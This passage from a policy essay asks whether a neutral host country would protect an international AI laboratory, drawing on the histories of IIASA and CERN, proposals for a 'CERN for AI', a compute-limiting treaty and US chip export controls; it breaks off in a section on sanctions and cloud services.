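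The Soviet side preferred Vienna partly because Austria was neutral. Its other reasons were that the city was close and cheap, had cultural attractions and few strikes, and already hosted other international organisations, and that the Austrian government was offering buildings and favourable tax treatment. It is hard to tell how much neutrality mattered among these reasons. But the Soviets evidently did not consider it essential, because in July 1969 Gvishiani and Bundy agreed orally to put the institute in the United Kingdom, a member of NATO. The agreement lapsed when new American negotiators took over, one of whom later said that nobody had told them about it.

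By October 1971 only Austria and France were still competing to host IIASA, and West Germany had joined the Soviet bloc in backing Vienna. Austria won because its offer was cheaper and legally simpler. The cost of renovating the French site at Fontainebleau kept rising until France withdrew it, and Austrian subsidies made Laxenburg significantly cheaper than any French alternative. Austria could also exempt the institute from taxes and customs duties without a treaty. France needed a formal agreement between governments to do the same, and neither the United States nor West Germany would sign one while an East German organisation was among the founders. A working group chose Laxenburg in September 1972, in a divided vote.

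Austria's neutrality therefore played a modest part in the choice. One superpower counted it in Vienna's favour, but it did not remove the other's objections. It may have mattered more indirectly, since it had presumably helped Vienna attract the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lent the new institute rooms and staff in its first months. But a country outside both blocs would probably have lost to France if it had no money to offer, and a NATO member might well have won with Austria's subsidies and tax rules.

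### The American withdrawal

In 1981 a British weekly, Now!, alleged that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of the institute's external relations, was involved in spying on oil exploration in the North Sea. Belozerov denied it, but he resigned at once to protect the institute and went home. Before then, colleagues had suspected several people from both blocs of working for intelligence services, and Raiffa had chosen to tolerate them, to the dismay of American officials. McDonald thinks the suspects from the Soviet bloc were mostly there to watch their compatriots.

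Ronald Reagan had become president that January, and American policy towards the Soviet Union had shifted from building ties to applying pressure. His administration's budget for 1982 halved the funds for the science foundation's international programmes, and the foundation decided to drop IIASA. It said that it had other priorities, that the Soviets were not reciprocating, and that the research was poor. Congress restored the money, but the administration removed it from the next budget and added a fourth reason, national security. Congress rejected the first three reasons and left the fourth to the president, though it said the evidence did not clearly support it.

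The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the classified documents and still wanted to stay in the institute. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, replied in March 1982 that the withdrawal was final. He complained of Soviet abuse of the institute, but also said continued support would be inappropriate after Poland imposed martial law, an objection the institute could not have met even by dismissing every suspected spy.

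Meadows (1987), an environmental scientist who knew the institute well, called the spying charge laughable. She pointed out that acid rain was hardly a sensitive subject, that all the work was open, and that the Soviets could have copied the institute's outdated computers and software from a hundred other places. She was defending colleagues, and she had not seen the classified record. According to McDonald, some people who knew that record thought it fully justified the withdrawal, while others considered it an embarrassment to the American intelligence services.

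The National Academy left at the end of 1982, but because the institute was nongovernmental, another private body could take its place. A group of American supporters, including two former directors, persuaded the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take over the membership. For 1983 it raised $1.15 million from private sources, which covered 57 percent of the American dues. The Soviet academy paid its full 1982 amount of $1.92 million. The other members could have insisted that the Americans pay in full, but they accepted less for most of the decade.

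Other countries' reactions to the American withdrawal nearly caused the institute to collapse. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, left in 1982. It cited the American decision and a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research plan, though it later retracted the second reason. A British engineering body offered to replace it but could not find the money. Meadows claimed that Reagan had talked Margaret Thatcher into ending British participation. That would be a clear case of a powerful state working through an ally, but McDonald does not report it, and the Royal Society had been complaining about the institute for years.

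The Soviet Union came even closer to leaving for good. High-level officials in Moscow decided to withdraw because they saw no reason to pay if the American government did not. Gvishiani gathered Communist Party secretaries to lobby his superior, who persuaded Yuri Andropov, then the head of the KGB and soon to be the Soviet leader. The Soviet Union stayed, which allowed the institute to survive the American government's departure.

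### The return of American money

In 1984 the American government agreed to consider supporting individual IIASA projects if they passed a security review. The American Academy applied for $500,000 for six projects in October 1985, and the National Security Council rejected the application in March 1987. Later applications were more successful, but each took 14 to 15 months. Other members envied the arrangement because they also wanted to pay less and choose their favourite projects. In 1987 IIASA's Council formally revised the contributions to match what members were actually paying.

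The institute also changed some of its practices to satisfy American officials. American export rules applied to equipment in Laxenburg even though Austria was neutral. During the 1980s the institute rearranged its international computer connections. In 1989 two security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories inspected its computers, and the institute adopted new procedures. McDonald could not establish which of these steps mattered. By 1989 the Cold War was ending, and American officials had much less to worry about.

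Full support returned under President George H. W. Bush, but with conditions. In December 1989 his science adviser said the administration wanted the institute to focus on global environmental change and the reform of formerly communist economies. It would pay for research, but not simply for membership. In 1991 the Council adopted a new strategic plan centred on these two subjects. The institute's director, Peter de Janosi, had previously coordinated much of the lobbying in Washington.

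This was influence but not capture, because both subjects fitted the institute's stated purpose and the other members wanted much the same. The formerly communist countries had strong reasons to study economic reform, and Japan accepted global change as a subject as long as it included technology. If Washington had insisted on a subject that the rest opposed, the Council could have voted it down, although by then the members had already gone without the American contribution once and knew what that was like.

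### Members at war since 2022

The institute's membership has since spread well beyond the two Cold War blocs. At the end of 2025 it had 19 member organisations, according to IIASA's *Annual Report 2025*, including the academies of Russia and Ukraine and organisations from the United States, China, Iran and Israel.

The Russian academy stayed in IIASA after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when many Western institutions cut their ties with Russian science. ALLEA, the European federation of academies, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. IIASA's director at the time, Albert van Jaarsveld, signed a public message condemning the invasion and saying Russian troops must leave. According to IIASA's *Pleas for peace*, he also signed a letter in *Nature* arguing that scientists should keep working with Russians except where the work had military implications. The letter warned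 that an institution that loses its standing as a "neutral broker" never gets it back. This is a looser idea of neutrality than the Red Cross's, because van Jaarsveld took a side on the war while keeping membership open to both countries.

Austria belongs to the European Union and applies its sanctions against Russia. The Russian academy has kept its place because IIASA's Council, which does not have to follow Austrian foreign policy on membership, did not remove it. This openness has done IIASA some harm. In IIASA's *Annual report* (2023), the Council's chair attributed a small fall in membership to unpredictable political events and called the war the largest disruption.

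The United States is still a member, but on different terms than in 1972. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation awarded the institute $4.19 million to cover American membership contributions for five years. The grant's abstract, reproduced in Bureauify's *Support for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)*, justifies the funding partly by saying that IIASA will support American leadership in science. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to leave dozens of international bodies, including the UN's climate panel. IIASA is not among the exits described in Science|Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations* (2026).

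By April 2026 the National Science Foundation had also replaced the National Academy as the American member (IIASA, 2026), so a government agency now both holds the membership and pays for it. In 1982 the White House could cut off the money, but a private academy decided whether to remain a member. A president who wanted to leave today could instruct the agency to withdraw. The protection that private membership gave American participation has largely gone, although the institute might find another private academy to step in, as it did in the 1980s.

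China will double its contribution from 2026, and the institute badly needs the money. According to IIASA's *Financials*, members' contributions fell from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025, when they made up 27 percent of its income, compared with about half in 2020. Most of the rest comes from research contracts and grants. IIASA ranks disruption by outside financial and political decisions as its greatest risk, and its staff made temporary personal sacrifices in 2025 to help balance the budget. Its published funders include the US Navy's research office and Beihang University in Beijing, which has long-standing ties to the Chinese defence industry and works with the institute on air pollution. A suspicious official in Washington or Beijing could object to this list, though having funders on both sides makes it harder for one of them to dominate.

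### How far neutrality helped

IIASA kept its Soviet members when the American government objected to their presence and withdrew a large part of the institute's budget. This meets the definition of independence as the ability to decide against a government's wishes and survive. The institute gave way on smaller matters, such as its computers.

Very little of this resistance came from Austria's neutrality. McDonald credits political support at the highest level, first-rate researchers, the nongovernmental form, a membership wider than the two superpowers, and the balance of posts, subjects and votes. He also says the Cold War may have helped, because politics was more stable with two dominant powers than it is with several. For a new institute, he would want stronger organisations in each member country to defend it at home, and more money from industry and philanthropists. He does not list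 a neutral host among his lessons for future institutes, and founders could adopt all his recommendations in a NATO country.

The best argument for neutrality comes from Bundy and Gvishiani's abandoned plan, agreed in 1969, to put the institute in Britain. Britain's own academy left in the same year as the American one, and the British government might have come under pressure to close the institute or refuse visas to its Soviet staff. Austria had no obligation to an ally, and its government, which had helped the institute from the beginning, did not follow the Americans out. A neutral host therefore reduced the risk that loyalty to an ally would bring the institute down, but most of the allies stayed in too. These included the organisations of Canada, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, all NATO members, and several Western European governments urged Washington to reconsider.

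IIASA was also lucky that the United States had private foundations willing to pay for something its government opposed, and that Gvishiani had access to the right people in Moscow. A new laboratory could copy the charter, but it could not count on having someone with Gvishiani's connections.

### Why AI research would be harder to protect

IIASA's research on insects in Canadian forests, energy supplies, ageing populations and acid rain threatened almost nobody, but American officials still raised security objections for most of a decade. Governments already regard frontier models as strategic, so the same objections to a laboratory building such models would be much stronger, and Congress would be unlikely to dispute them.

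Some of IIASA's rules would also be difficult to copy. IIASA dealt with the risk of spying by having no secrets, but a frontier laboratory that published everything might give a dangerous model to anyone who wanted one. If it kept secrets, foreign intelligence services would have reason to infiltrate it, and member governments would have reason to demand control over hiring. The director's freedom to choose staff was hard to win even for the study of water pollution, and it might not survive those demands.

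Access to computers was already an issue in 1970, when the Soviets hinted in a confidential paper that they might join only if the institute were exempt from the American embargo on computer exports to the Soviet Union. The Americans did not take the hint seriously, and the Soviets dropped the matter. They could do so because systems analysts could do useful work on ordinary computers. China could not drop such a demand as easily if a laboratory needed advanced chips.

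Replacing a lost funder would also cost far more for an AI laboratory. The American Academy replaced more than half of the US contribution to IIASA by raising $1.15 million. If one country paid a third of the Centre for Future Generations' €35 billion computing plan, the same share the United States paid of IIASA's budget, its departure would leave a gap of nearly €4 billion a year, which no academy could fill by appealing to foundations.

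A supporter of a neutral laboratory could reply that it need not build frontier models. It could develop tests for dangerous behaviour, study accidents and forecast the effects of AI on employment. This work is much closer to what IIASA does and to much of what Fischer and Wenger proposed. Such a laboratory might also become more useful over time. In 1974 IIASA's Council considered the law of the sea too political, but from 1986 a United Nations commission used the institute's model of acid rain as the main scientific support for negotiations on air pollution across Europe. By then IIASA had spent fourteen years earning the confidence of both sides. A laboratory that tested AI models could probably earn it in the same way, provided the companies and governments that own the models let its researchers examine them.

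## CERN and the plans to copy it for AI

IIASA's founders kept governments at a distance by making academies its members, whereas CERN's founders bound governments to their laboratory by treaty. Many people who now want a large public AI laboratory take CERN as their model. CERN has done excellent physics on the edge of Geneva for seventy years, and its break with Russia makes it possible to judge the treaty's contribution separately from the neutral host's.

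### How the treaty protects CERN

Twelve European states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which came into force the following year. Under the convention, the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. These rules are entrenched, meaning that nobody who runs the laboratory or pays for it can change them alone, because every member state must accept an amendment in writing. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members, so Slovenia, which joined in 2025, could stop the other 24 from bringing in weapons research.

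Each CERN member has one vote but pays in proportion to its national income, on a scale that the governing Council revises every three years. Strasser (2009) notes in *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe* that France, West Germany and Britain provided almost three-quarters of the money in the early years. They had three of the twelve votes, so the smaller members could outvote them. At IIASA, by contrast, the two largest payers could block each other.

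A member that gives notice of withdrawal from CERN remains a member until the end of the following financial year, so a government that gave notice in March 2027 would have to pay until the end of 2028. By contrast, the American academy left IIASA only nine months after the White House's final refusal.

CERN's convention allows each member state up to two delegates on the Council. By custom, one represents the government and the other the country's scientists, so a physicist is usually present when ministries disagree. The Council approves the research programmes and the budget, and appoints the director-general by a two-thirds majority of all member states. The staff may not take instructions from any government, and the member states promise not to try to influence the staff.

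CERN also has legal personality in every member state and negotiates immunities with each one. Such immunities typically keep the host state's police out of an organisation's buildings and the state's courts out of its affairs. According to CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004), a 1955 agreement defines its status in Switzerland. CERN has a similar agreement with France, a NATO member, because the site has extended across the border since the 1960s. The immunities therefore come from agreements that any state can sign, neutral or not.

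The treaty restricts what happens inside the laboratory, which is all a charter can do. It doesn't oblige members to share information they consider sensitive, and it cannot stop an army from reading CERN's publications.

### Why CERN went to Geneva

In October 1952 the planners chose Geneva for CERN over Copenhagen, Arnhem in the Netherlands and Longjumeau, near Paris. CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice to the city's central position in Europe, Switzerland's neutrality during the war and the international organisations already there. *CERN and Switzerland* (2024), by the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT), also mentions the beautiful surroundings. geneve-int.ch's *The boson finds a home* adds that France was not unhappy to see a French-speaking city win. Neutrality counted for more here than in IIASA's move to Austria, but it was one reason among several.

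Many Swiss thought that hosting CERN would damage their country's neutrality. Geneva's communists gathered enough signatures to force a vote on banning nuclear research institutes from the canton, arguing that the laboratory would serve the Western bloc. William Rappard, who had helped bring the League of Nations to Geneva, asked whether Hitler's Germany would have respected Swiss territory if such an institute had been there. He had a point, since the Hague conventions protect a neutral state only as long as the belligerents honour them. Voters rejected the ban in June 1953 by 16,539 to 7,332.

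The Swiss government had already set conditions for taking part. According to Strasser, it told its delegates in 1951 that the laboratory must be open to all European nations, including those in the East, have no secrets, and pursue purely scientific and civilian aims. Swiss physicists had asked for much the same, because they did not want to work under secrecy like that of the American national laboratories. They also thought a site in a neutral country would help keep the military out. Max Petitpierre, the foreign minister, was prepared to give up hosting the laboratory if it became an organisation of the Western bloc.

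France and Italy privately wanted to admit only Western Europeans, while Britain wanted to let in the Commonwealth and the United States. The French solution was to let any state apply but give every existing member a veto. This satisfied Switzerland, whose policy required only that Eastern countries be able to apply. The historian John Krige, whom Strasser quotes, says the solution "preserved the appearance of openness while masking the reality of exclusivity." Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow, was the only communist country among the founders.

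Swiss neutrality thus had most of its effect before CERN existed. As the likely host, Switzerland had more influence than its small contribution would have given it, and it used that influence to get the ban on military work and the duty to publish into the convention. Those rules now bind CERN whether or not Switzerland stays neutral. An AI laboratory could benefit from a neutral founder in the same way, even if it were located in another country, because a neutral government has a stronger motive than most to insist on such rules.

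### The break with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and its cooperation agreement normally renewed automatically every five years. The two sides first formalised their collaboration in 1967, and it continued through the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan.

The Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That June, in a resolution on a related institute, the CERN Council (2022) denounced the invasion as illegal. In December 2023 it decided to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus expire in 2024. CERN (2023) announced that all relations with institutions in the two countries would then end, but that Russian and Belarusian scientists with posts elsewhere could stay.

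Estimates of the number of people affected vary widely. In March 2022 Courthouse News reported that nearly 7 percent of some 18,000 researchers, or about 1,200 people, had links to Russian institutions. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) puts the prewar number at about 1,000, including several hundred from an institute at Dubna, near Moscow, that kept its own agreement. As the deadline approached in 2024, a CERN spokesman counted fewer than 500, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* gives over 400. The later counts are probably lower because they exclude Dubna and because some people had already left. About 90 people found posts in other countries and could continue.

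CERN lost money too. Physics Today reports that Russia had been due to pay 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards running the experiments and to supply equipment worth 50 million francs for upgrades. CERN and its partners had to cover both.

The Council votes in secret, but The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* reports the result. Seventeen of the 23 members at the time voted to end the agreement, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. The decision needed a two-thirds majority, or 16 votes, so two more abstentions would have defeated it. France, which hosts CERN with Switzerland, voted with the majority. Austria evidently did too, since it is not listed among the countries that abstained. Switzerland and Austria, the two countries whose permanent neutrality international law recognises, therefore voted differently, though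 neither voted to keep Russia.

CERN condemned one party to a war and broke off relations with it, while Switzerland, its host, abstained. A defender of the first premise could fairly say that Switzerland behaved as a neutral country should. But CERN did not stay neutral, because a treaty laboratory follows its member states, and the host is only one of them.

### The exception for Dubna

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna is a treaty organisation with 16 members, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia. In June 2024 the Council also considered ending its agreement with the institute. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), an article first published by the science outlet T-invariant, reports that 13 of the 23 members voted to end it, three fewer than necessary. Many others abstained, and Swissinfo found that only Hungary was clearly opposed. The agreement continued, but only scientists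 already involved with CERN could take part, and the two sides could not start new projects.

CERN's spokesman justified the exception by saying that Dubna, like CERN, is an international body. Critics called that a formality. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's main experiments, told Physics Today that nearly 80 percent of Dubna's budget and 93 percent of its employees come from Russia. President Putin visited Dubna a week before the vote and, according to Swissinfo, said afterwards that this kind of joint work between science and industry was crucial to Russia's security. An institution can have many members and still depend almost entirely on one of them. An AI laboratory would run the same risk if a single country supplied most of its money or chips.

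Even if a laboratory admits scientists from both sides of a war, their governments can stop them from coming. Some physicists hoped that Dubna would give Russians a neutral affiliation through which they could return to Geneva, but Russian officials prevented this as well. Meduza reports that Mikhail Kovalchuk, the president of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute and a close associate of Putin, forbade his staff to use the arrangement. He called the return of his scientists from CERN a gift to Russia.

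### Was CERN right to break with Russia?

Supporters of the break pointed out that Russian research institutes had endorsed the war and that some did military work. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's representative at the Council, warned in The Times that Dubna gave Russian spies a back door to the latest science. Gerson Sher, who spent fifty years promoting scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, supported a boycott. He told Physics Today that the Cold War was no guide to a "hot war" and that relations would resume once the fighting ended.

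Opponents thought that CERN was giving up what made it valuable in a divided world. The German physicist Hannes Jung told Swissinfo that excluding Russia could lead to the exclusion of other countries. Sasha Glazov, who grew up in Dubna and works in Hamburg, feared that young Russians would turn to China or put their skills to military use.

The spying argument is weak in CERN's case, because the laboratory publishes its results anyway. Jung's worry about precedent is reasonable, but the convention protects members much better than it protected Russia, an outsider whose agreement could lapse. The Council can expel a member only for failing to meet its obligations under the convention, which do not include keeping out of wars. If China and the United States were both full members of an AI laboratory with CERN's rules, the others could not remove either of them just for starting a war. A laboratory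 that admitted China only as a partner could drop it at the next renewal.

### From Marcus to Brundage

Gary Marcus, an American psychologist and critic of deep learning, made an early case for a "CERN for AI" in the New York Times in 2017. He thought university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems and companies were too interested in advertising and quick products. He argued that an international project, perhaps to teach machines to read with real understanding, could tackle such problems and make the results a public good. He wanted CERN's scale and openness, but his argument did not depend on a neutral host.

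The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has the most detailed European design. Its €35 billion plan would cost almost €12 billion a year, roughly ten times what CERN spends. A board of member states would oversee the laboratory. Only like-minded countries could join, which is close to the opposite of what the Swiss demanded in 1951. Switzerland might well qualify as a friendly democracy with strong universities, but its neutrality would not help its application, and might hurt it if the other members wanted to use the laboratory's work for defence.

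Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy until 2024, published a more ambitious version that December. He proposed that many countries and companies pool their resources in a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, to develop advanced AI safely and in everyone's interest. If the leading developers joined, they would no longer be racing one another and could take more time over safety and security. The plan relies on broad membership to earn trust, whereas the Swiss proposals rely on neutrality. Broad membership is attractive because a member government has less need to take the project on trust. But the plan needs the consent of the companies and governments that are now ahead, and they have the most to lose by sharing.

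### What the European Union is building

In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres that governments and companies would finance together. The Commission likened the partnership to a CERN for AI, but a data centre that rents computing time to businesses has little in common with a laboratory like CERN, which has its own staff and research programme and a duty to publish.

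RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is closer to research but far smaller. The Commission launched it as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million, about 0.3 percent of the sum the Centre for Future Generations proposes. It is a virtual institute that connects existing laboratories and helps their scientists get computing power, data and training. Much of its purpose is to bring AI into other sciences, such as medicine and climate research. It has no treaty of its own, so it lacks the protection that makes CERN hard to redirect.

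In 2018 CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories then named CLAIRE, called for a real equivalent of CERN. It complains that the EU's plans lack the attributes that made the original succeed. The most important of these in its early proposals was a central site where researchers from all over Europe would meet, with equipment that no single country could afford. The complaint is justified if Europe wants to build frontier models, which need many chips working closely together and a large team that knows how to use them. A network of laboratories may be better if the aim is to help a hospital in Porto use a model that already exists.

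Switzerland could be excluded from any of these projects. In 2021 it broke off talks on a broad treaty with the EU, which then denied it full membership of Horizon Europe, the research programme that now pays for RAISE. Swiss scientists could no longer lead most projects or receive EU grants. Full participation returned only in 2025, and the programme ends in 2027. The EU can also reserve sensitive projects for its own members. Swiss neutrality did not cause the 2021 exclusion or prevent it. EU membership would be more useful than neutrality to Swiss researchers who want to work on a European frontier model.

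### Middle powers and international AGI projects

Several plans since 2025 have included countries outside Europe. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" develop advanced AI together. These are countries with substantial talent and money that cannot match the United States or China alone. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, supported the general idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when he urged middle powers to act together instead of each bargaining with a great power.

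A middle-power laboratory resembles Wilhelm's "third AI research pole" and may be the most realistic way to get one. It would not be strictly neutral, because most of the likely members are American allies, and they would be trying to depend less on the United States, not to treat it and China alike. Officials in Beijing would probably see the laboratory as a second Western effort. Including some non-aligned countries, such as India or Brazil, would make it look more independent but would also make it harder for members to agree on what to keep secret.

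In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer Intelsat to CERN as a model because they expect the main uses of AGI to be commercial. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries set it up in 1964 under interim agreements and left the permanent rules for later. Votes depended on investment, and the United States began with about 61 percent. Other countries accepted this because they got a valuable service and a share of the profits. The Soviet Union stayed out and later set up a rival.

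Intelsat succeeded without claiming to be neutral. Its history suggests that many governments will join a project dominated by one great power if the terms are good enough, but that the other great power won't.

The furthest-reaching plan came earlier, in 2023, when Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. The consortium would have no rivals to be neutral between, but it would have to be neutral among its members, who would fight over its hiring, its secrets and the benefits of its work. There would also be more to gain from capturing it than from capturing any laboratory with competitors.

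Fischer and Wenger's hub is the only one of these plans that combines a neutral host with membership open to any state. It is also one of the least ambitious, since it would do basic research and study risks. The plans for building the most powerful systems either exclude the main rivals or require them to agree first.

### Is AI too valuable for a CERN?

Critics of the analogy say that governments let CERN be open because particle physics had little military or commercial value. They argue that this reason doesn't apply to AI, which is already useful to armies and worth a great deal to companies.

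Founding CERN was harder than this suggests. In 1952 nuclear physics was among the most militarily sensitive sciences, and several of the countries involved, including Switzerland, had atomic bomb programmes. The founders made a shared laboratory possible by choosing its work carefully. Strasser explains that they built a particle accelerator rather than a reactor, which would have produced plutonium and been much closer to weapons.

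The same history shows the limits of this method. Around 1960 European scientists wanted an organisation like CERN for space research. Britain offered to contribute Blue Streak, a ballistic missile it no longer needed and hoped to convert into a civilian launcher. Sweden and Switzerland refused, because a rocket that can carry a satellite can also carry a warhead. The Europeans created two organisations instead. One did scientific research with satellites, and the three neutral countries, Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, could support it. The other developed the launcher, and none of the three joined it.

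A frontier model is much more like the launcher than the satellite. The same model can help a chemist design a drug or a soldier find targets, and nobody can build one that has only peaceful uses. If neutral governments applied the standard they used in the 1960s, they might have to refuse to host or join a laboratory that built frontier models. They could still take part in one that only tested and studied models, although its results could also help someone build better systems.

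Openness is an even harder problem. Swiss officials called CERN a "glass house" because a laboratory that publishes everything cannot hide military research. Friedrich Wahlen, Petitpierre's successor, admitted in 1962 that it could be hard to tell whether a space experiment had a military motive. He thought the best safeguard was perhaps the duty to publish, along with every member's right to send its citizens to join any experiment. A frontier AI laboratory that could not publish everything might still let scientists from every member state work on every project, but then any of them could take its secrets home.

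The commercial value of AI poses another problem. CERN invented the World Wide Web and gave it away in 1993, and companies elsewhere made most of the money from it. CERN's members could accept this because they were paying for physics. Governments that had put €35 billion into AI would want to know who would profit, and would probably insist on patents, licences or a share of the work for their own companies.

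CERN also took a long time to set up. Raoul Dautry, a French science administrator, got a resolution for a European centre passed in December 1949, and the first accelerator started up in 1957. At that pace, an AI laboratory proposed in 2018, when OpenAI released its first GPT model, would be opening about now. Supporters can reply that data centres take less time to build than accelerators, and that Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, less than a year after its interim agreements. An AI laboratory could also start under interim agreements, but it would lack the protections that make CERN worth copying until its permanent treaty was in force.

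### A treaty with inspections instead of a laboratory

Some of the people most worried about dangerous AI think a joint laboratory is the wrong kind of institution, because it would add another developer to the race unless it replaced the existing ones. They would prefer a treaty that limits what everyone may build and an agency that checks compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

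Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted such an agreement in 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than a million billion billion operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed, and would monitor somewhat smaller ones. Owners of more than a handful of advanced chips would have to move them into declared data centres, where inspectors could count the chips and check what they were being used for. Enforcement is feasible in principle because training a large model takes a lot of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make. It would become harder if developers learned to train dangerous systems with much less computing power.

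If such a treaty worked, it would do more for safety than any laboratory, because it would bind the developers most likely to cause a disaster. But it needs the United States and China, and neither has agreed to anything like it, while a laboratory can start with whichever countries are willing. Even before a treaty existed, a joint laboratory could supply the tests, software and trained people that inspections would need. And if governments banned private work on the most powerful systems, they might want one shared laboratory where that work could continue.

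An inspection agency does not need a neutral seat either. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose members include the United States, Russia and China, is based in The Hague, in a NATO country. It matters more whether a state lets the inspectors in. North Korea expelled the nuclear agency's inspectors in 2002 and 2009, even though the agency is based in neutral Austria. A state can also object to particular inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred several experienced ones, reportedly French and German, after their governments had criticised it. Swiss or Austrian inspectors would be harder to reject on such grounds, so a neutral country might contribute more to an AI treaty by training inspectors than by hosting the agency.

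## How powerful states can press a laboratory in a neutral country

When the American government turned against IIASA in the 1980s, it applied pressure mainly by withdrawing its funding, and the institute survived. An AI laboratory would be easier to hurt because it needs advanced chips, software and probably cloud services from American companies, and its host country needs foreign markets. The second premise, that a laboratory in a neutral country can refuse the demands of states, is true only if the laboratory could keep operating after losing some of these things.

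### Chip export licences

American companies, above all Nvidia, design nearly all the chips that developers outside China use to train large models. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them, but American export rules also cover foreign-made chips if the manufacturer used American software or equipment. A Swiss laboratory therefore cannot avoid the rules by ordering from Taiwan.

In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into groups and limited how much computing power some of them could import. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* lists the 18 countries that were exempt. Switzerland fell into a middle group, whose members could import only a fixed amount. CH++, a Swiss non-profit that promotes science and technology, put the Swiss limit for 2025 to 2027 at about 16,500 of the newest chips, and thought the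 country's 20 largest companies could easily use 60 percent of them.

By CH++'s conversion rate, that limit equals about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. This is more than four times what Switzerland's largest supercomputer contains, so it would have been generous for a research institute. But it would have severely constrained a frontier developer, since the American company xAI had already put 100,000 H100s into a single data centre in Memphis.

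Guy Parmelin, the Swiss economics minister, said the classification was difficult to understand. Neutrality does not explain it, since Ireland, also neutral, was exempt, while Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the same group as Switzerland. American officials evidently did not treat neutrality as a reason for either suspicion or trust.

According to CH++'s *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential*, the rule would have let approved buyers exceed the limit and receive up to the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027, if they met strict security requirements. A laboratory that had promised Chinese and American researchers equal access would probably have found this approval hard to get. It might then have quietly dropped the promise, so the American government could have changed the laboratory's policy without refusing it any chips.

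The Commerce Department withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have burdened American firms and offended dozens of friendly countries. That left the controls of 2022 and 2023, which require licences mainly for China and a list of other countries that does not include Switzerland. A Swiss buyer normally needs a licence only if its parent company is headquartered in China, so Huawei's centre in Zurich would need one but a Swiss foundation would not.

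The department issued two warnings on the same day. A company might need a licence if it knew that someone would use its chips to train models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence, even outside China. Anyone who used Huawei's AI chips also risked breaking American export rules. A laboratory that bought Chinese hardware to reduce its dependence on the United States could therefore face American penalties.

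### The Alps supercomputer

A chip embargo works slowly, as the Swiss supercomputer Alps shows. Alps is in Lugano, at ETH Zurich's Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and runs on 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator. EPFL's *Switzerland and AI* (2025) describes Alps as a public asset, open to researchers in Switzerland and beyond, and as the world's seventh most powerful supercomputer at the time.

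EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024) presented the Alps supercomputer as a way to protect Switzerland's "digital sovereignty". This is only partly true. ETH Zurich decides who may use Alps and for what, and foreign companies cannot reserve it for their own customers, but no Swiss company could make the chips needed to replace it.

Alps would keep running under a new American rule. Maria Grazia Giuffreda, the centre's associate director, told Swissinfo that the centre had enough chips for the time being, but that lasting restrictions might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. Researchers could do a great deal with the existing machine in the meantime. EPFL expected training an open Swiss language model to take about three million hours of chip time, which all of Alps could supply in less than two weeks. But chips become outdated within a few years, as Marcel Salathé, who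 co-directs EPFL's AI centre, pointed out. A laboratory under an embargo could therefore do useful research for several years, but it would fall steadily further behind the frontier.

### Cloud services and sanctions on individuals

A powerful state can suddenly cut off services that an institution abroad relies on. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court, a treaty organisation in The Hague that tries people for war crimes. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans and American companies to provide services to Karim Khan, the court's British chief prosecutor. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, an email provider in Geneva, and that British banks had blocked his money.

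Microsoft disputed the impression this gave, saying that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection and had never suspended its services to the court itself. Both statements can be true, since the news agency wrote about Khan's email account and Microsoft about its contract with the court. It remains unclear who disconnected him. If Microsoft did, an American supplier enforced American policy inside a treaty organisation. If the court did it to protect everyone else's email, the pressure was even more effective, because the court carried out the sanction itself.

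The court then prepared for further disruption. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the court had paid its staff for the rest of the year in advance, in case sanctions on the whole institution cut it off from its banks. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs from a company owned by the German state.

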